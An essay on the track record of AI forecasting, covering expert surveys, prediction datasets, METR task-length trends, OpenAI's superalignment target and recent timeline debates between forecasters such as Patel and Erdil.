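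Other specialists were more cautious than Simon and Minsky, whose forecasts make the early field look much more hopeful than it was. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists in or near the field when a computer would show adult human-level intelligence. Of the 63 who answered this question, one chose ten years, 16 chose twenty, 20 chose fifty and 26 chose more than fifty. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022.

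### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined a much larger collection. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an American non-profit, had gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. The resulting years often differed by fifty years.

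Armstrong and Sotala used the collection to test two popular theories. One is that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 gave dates within five years of the expected death. The theory also implies that older forecasters would predict shorter waits. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes AI Impacts' cleaned-up version of the collection with 65 predictions, reports almost no correlation between age and predicted wait.

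The other theory is that forecasters always put AI 15 to 25 years away, which is near enough to make their work seem important and far enough that nobody can prove them wrong soon. This theory fit the predictions better than the first. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions looked just like non-expert predictions and past failed ones.

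In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. The published data had no column for expertise. One column recorded how each forecaster had arrived at the date, and exactly 62 entries were labeled "expert authority", which seems to have meant either an expert's intuition without further argument or a non-expert's reliance on experts. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

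Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's field, separating people who work specifically on AGI from other AI researchers.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

After the correction, predictions still cluster 10 to 25 years ahead, though much more strongly among AGI researchers than among other AI researchers. The finding that people do not fit their predicted dates to their own lifetimes also holds. But the corrected data do not support the claim that experts and non-experts predict alike, since AGI researchers were clearly more optimistic than most. People who believe AGI is near are also more likely to choose to work on it. The difference doesn't show that any group was more accurate, because most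 of the predicted dates had not yet passed.

Public predictions are also a biased sample of what people in the field think, because someone who expects AI in the distant future has little reason to write an article about it. AI Impacts compared public predictions with surveys of similar people and found that survey respondents gave dates roughly a decade later on average, though about half of the surveys showed little difference.

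### What surveys of AI researchers found

Grace and her colleagues have since run several large surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance of reaching each milestone by the dates below.

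| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2023 survey also drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, according to AI Impacts, so some of the change could come from asking different people. The 2023 respondents gave a 10 percent chance of machines reaching this point within three years, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*.

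The wording of the questions affected forecasts far more than the year of the survey. In 2023, researchers forecast that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people 69 years before they could do every occupation. The first ability should imply the second, because occupations are made up of tasks. Respondents also gave later dates when asked for the probability by a certain year than when asked for the year at which the probability reaches a certain level. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that such effects make it hard to compare its results with those of a 2019 survey that reworded the questions.

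The same survey answers can produce different headline dates, depending on how analysts process them. Each respondent gives only three points, such as a 10 percent chance by one year and a 50 percent chance by another. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst must then choose how to fit a curve to each person's points and how to combine thousands of curves. A researcher who answers such a survey in ten minutes is unlikely to have a stable view that all these methods would recover.

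### Early on mathematics, late on laundry

The surveys also asked about smaller milestones, some of which have come due. These are the 2016 researchers' median dates for five of them.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | About 2020 | A program beat top professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Robots were still slower in 2025 |
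| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Drive a lorry | 2027 | Driverless lorries began regular runs on a Texas highway in 2025 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam, a hard mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 |

The researchers forecast poker well and essays fairly well, but they were too optimistic about laundry and expected the mathematics contest to take 25 years longer than it did. They may have judged difficulty by what is hard for people. Folding a shirt is easy for people but very hard for robots, while a computer can practise on millions of mathematics problems and check many of its answers automatically.

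In a December 2024 survey described in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), over a thousand AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI solving a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium problems. AI solved one in September 2026, less than two years after the survey and about 28 years earlier than the median forecast. It solved the Riemann hypothesis that November.

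### Eighteen months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts from 2025 with progress up to October 2026. Many of the forecasts came from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel, in which Todd took part. He concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated progress, with superforecasters and the public furthest off and AI experts somewhat closer.

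| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% solved by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
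| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two measures were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster did worse than the table suggests. He had also given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a major open mathematical problem by the end of 2027.

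He checked some of these forecasts before they were due, which biases the results towards his conclusion for the reason Lehmann's simulation showed. For instance, his own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may still prove too high. But this bias is much too small to explain a score of 94 percent when Todd had expected 32.

Two older sets of forecasts also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict AI's score on MATH, a set of school contest problems. They expected about 13 percent by June 2022, but the actual score was 50 percent. In 2022 superforecasters in another tournament gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6 percent. Google DeepMind's model reached the gold-medal standard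 in July 2025.

These misses are not independent, because the gains in mathematics, programming and revenue all came from improvements in the same few models. The cautious view was also right on at least one subject, since Todd and most others expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and by Todd's account there hasn't been one.

### Company leaders

Todd found that company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. When they said something would happen in six months, a good forecast would have been six to 18 months.

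Prominent forecasts look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the one about the Olympiad gold medal had come true. The other four were wrong. Elon Musk predicted an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would soon write 90 percent of code, and Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists.

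Five forecasts are too few to measure anyone's accuracy, and the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing ones. It also counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, the same as one that never comes true, while Todd gives credit for being close. The site and Todd can both be right about the same people. A chief executive whose predicted dates are always a year too early misses every deadline, but may still be more useful than a researcher who says 2054. The executive also knows about unreleased models and has a reason to exaggerate what they can do.

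Some independent forecasters were too optimistic as well. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small group, the AI Futures Project, described month by month how AI might become superhuman within three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own work and found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Their error was considerable, but smaller than that of most of their critics.

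### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

The most widely quoted trend in AI comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests models. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of software tasks and then have AI models attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, though the model does not necessarily work for two hours itself.

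When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but closer to every four months in the most recent data. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

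Extending the seven-month trend from March 2025 would have given about seven hours by then, while the four-month trend gives 32 hours. Extending a trend worked very well, but only for people who chose the recent one, and in early 2025 it was reasonable to think the faster growth was temporary. Todd says many of his forecasts were too low because he put them halfway between the two trends.

Other people who adjusted the trend by judgement had mixed results. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls that there had been reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. The best model reached a little over two hours, in line with the recent trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance of less than about 40 hours.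 Seven weeks later METR estimated that a new model had reached 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. It now looks quite good, with the best public models at up to 27 hours in November, though the comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks.

Extending trends probably beats judgement here because it allows for ideas that nobody has had yet. A researcher asked how AI could solve FrontierMath has to imagine a method, and may say 2040 if they can't think of one. Someone extending the curve assumes only that thousands of well-funded researchers will keep finding improvements as often as before. People also find steady doubling hard to imagine. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that going from 2 to 4 percent on a test can be as big a step as going from 10 to 20.

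### How much the trend measures

Statisticians have found that the growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. For some tasks, METR has few or no measurements of how long humans take, so it has to estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

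Equal steps on the chart also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two to thirty minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A model could therefore go from three minutes to thirty much more easily than from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid early growth on the chart, but it cannot explain recent growth, because the best models passed thirty minutes long ago.

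A more serious doubt is whether success at tidy, checkable tasks carries over to ordinary work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics and programming but hard when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

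In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the trend with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that, at 80 percent reliability, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its research work and 41 times as long as Google's.

If real work improves at the same pace as the benchmark, a 33-fold gap puts it only about a year and a half behind, or five doublings at 3.6 months each. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and the benchmark will be of little use for predicting when AI will reach a given level outside the benchmark. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to tell whether it will continue.

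### Progress without a theory of intelligence

AI seems to be a counterexample to the idea that people must understand a problem before they can predict when it will be solved. Researchers still have no agreed theory of intelligence and cannot fully explain how their own models work. But around 2020 they found that a model's errors fall smoothly as developers add computing power and data. The method worked before anyone could explain why, as citrus juice did against scurvy.

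In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished predictions that AI needs only "grind", meaning a lot of hard work and money, from predictions that it needs new insights. They thought people are fairly good at predicting grind but not insight, and that anyone who extends a trend to predict AI must first show that grind is enough. Their example of a problem needing insight was the Riemann hypothesis. AI has now solved it, 14 years later, so enough grind in one field can evidently produce insights in another, though nobody in 2012 had shown that it would.

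Nearly all the successful forecasts were about measures such as test scores, task lengths and revenue. To predict when human-level AI will arrive from the METR trend, a forecaster also has to say what task length would be enough. The table shows when the trend would reach three possible thresholds, starting from the November 2026 figure of 27 hours and using both the recent doubling time and the older one.

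| Task length that would be enough | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 2027 | 2028 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 2028 | 2030 |
| A forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 2030 | 2033 |

With exponential growth, even the longest of these is fairly close, so someone who believes the trend measures the right thing doesn't need to know the threshold precisely. But if judgement or manual skill doesn't improve along with software skills, all six dates are irrelevant. For example, a model could be able to complete a year-long programming project but not to judge which projects are worth that much time.

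Some people who extended computing trends decades ago also look better now than most survey respondents. Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, repeated a forecast of human-level AI centred on 2028. Neither date has passed, and people are quoting these two forecasts because they now seem plausible. Kurzweil's record on other subjects is poor, but unlike most AI forecasters, he and Legg relied on a measured trend and did not move their dates each year.

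### A four-year target for alignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI far more capable than any human being to reliably do what people intend. The team, led by OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

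This was a target, and OpenAI said it was optimistic but could not guarantee success. Alignment was much less well understood than how to build a more capable model. Developers then relied largely on people to judge a model's answers, and nobody knew how to supervise a system whose work people cannot judge. Capability could be tracked with test scores, which rose year after year, but no comparable score would show that alignment was solved. OpenAI's standard was to convince other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved, which is hard to plan a schedule around.

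The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher and then run many copies of it. In December 2023 it published an experiment in which a weak model, similar to GPT-2, was used to train the much stronger GPT-4. On language tasks, the strong model performed much better than the weak one but below its own full ability. The result was encouraging, but the experiment was a stand-in for the real problem, since people had built both models and could check their answers.

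Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and *Fortune* reported that the team never received the promised fifth of computing power. The fusion researchers' defence applies here too, since nobody can say what the team would have achieved with the planned resources. Other groups, including one that Leike joined at Anthropic, have continued the work. The four-year deadline is July 2027. As of December 2026, alignment methods are still unreliable, and meeting the target would take a breakthrough in the next seven months that persuades a field with many sceptics.

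OpenAI's deadline depended on how fast AI would advance as well as on alignment research. If superintelligence arrives before anyone knows how to align it, missing this deadline will matter more than missing any predicted date for a cure.

### 2030 or 2040?

Forecasts of advanced AI have changed sharply in recent weeks. On 5 November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The AI Futures Project attributes most of this to AI itself, which it estimates sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4 percent under even their most aggressive model. They now expect AI to outperform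 a whole team of the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

The same group had therefore expected too much in 2025 and too little in August 2026. Forecasters should change their dates after surprising news, but this news is hard to assess. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate plausible, and says that much of the evidence it found most informative has several plausible interpretations. Anthropic removed most of that evidence from the published report, so outsiders can't check the number that moved these forecasts most.

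The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his forecast in November. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of progress in mathematics. That progress is strong evidence that experts can badly underestimate AI, but mathematics is also the field where a computer can most easily check its own work.

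The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, giving a median of 2040 for full automation in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil has long argued that research depends on experiments and computing power as well as on clever researchers, so a million copies of a brilliant AI scientist could still spend most of their time waiting for results. The ten-year gap is also partly because full automation includes physical work, which makes it harder than matching experts.

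In the same debate, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029. Superhuman AI in 2028 would therefore surprise Erdil but would not show that the forecast was unreasonable. If it still does not exist in 2031, that would count heavily against Patel's forecast but only slightly in favour of Erdil's. Evidence should come sooner from tasks that models now do badly, such as designing evaluations. If METR's staff begin to find AI-designed evaluations useful in 2027, Erdil will have less reason to expect a long wait. Patel's date will look too early if models can work for a month on checkable problems but still cannot design a good test.
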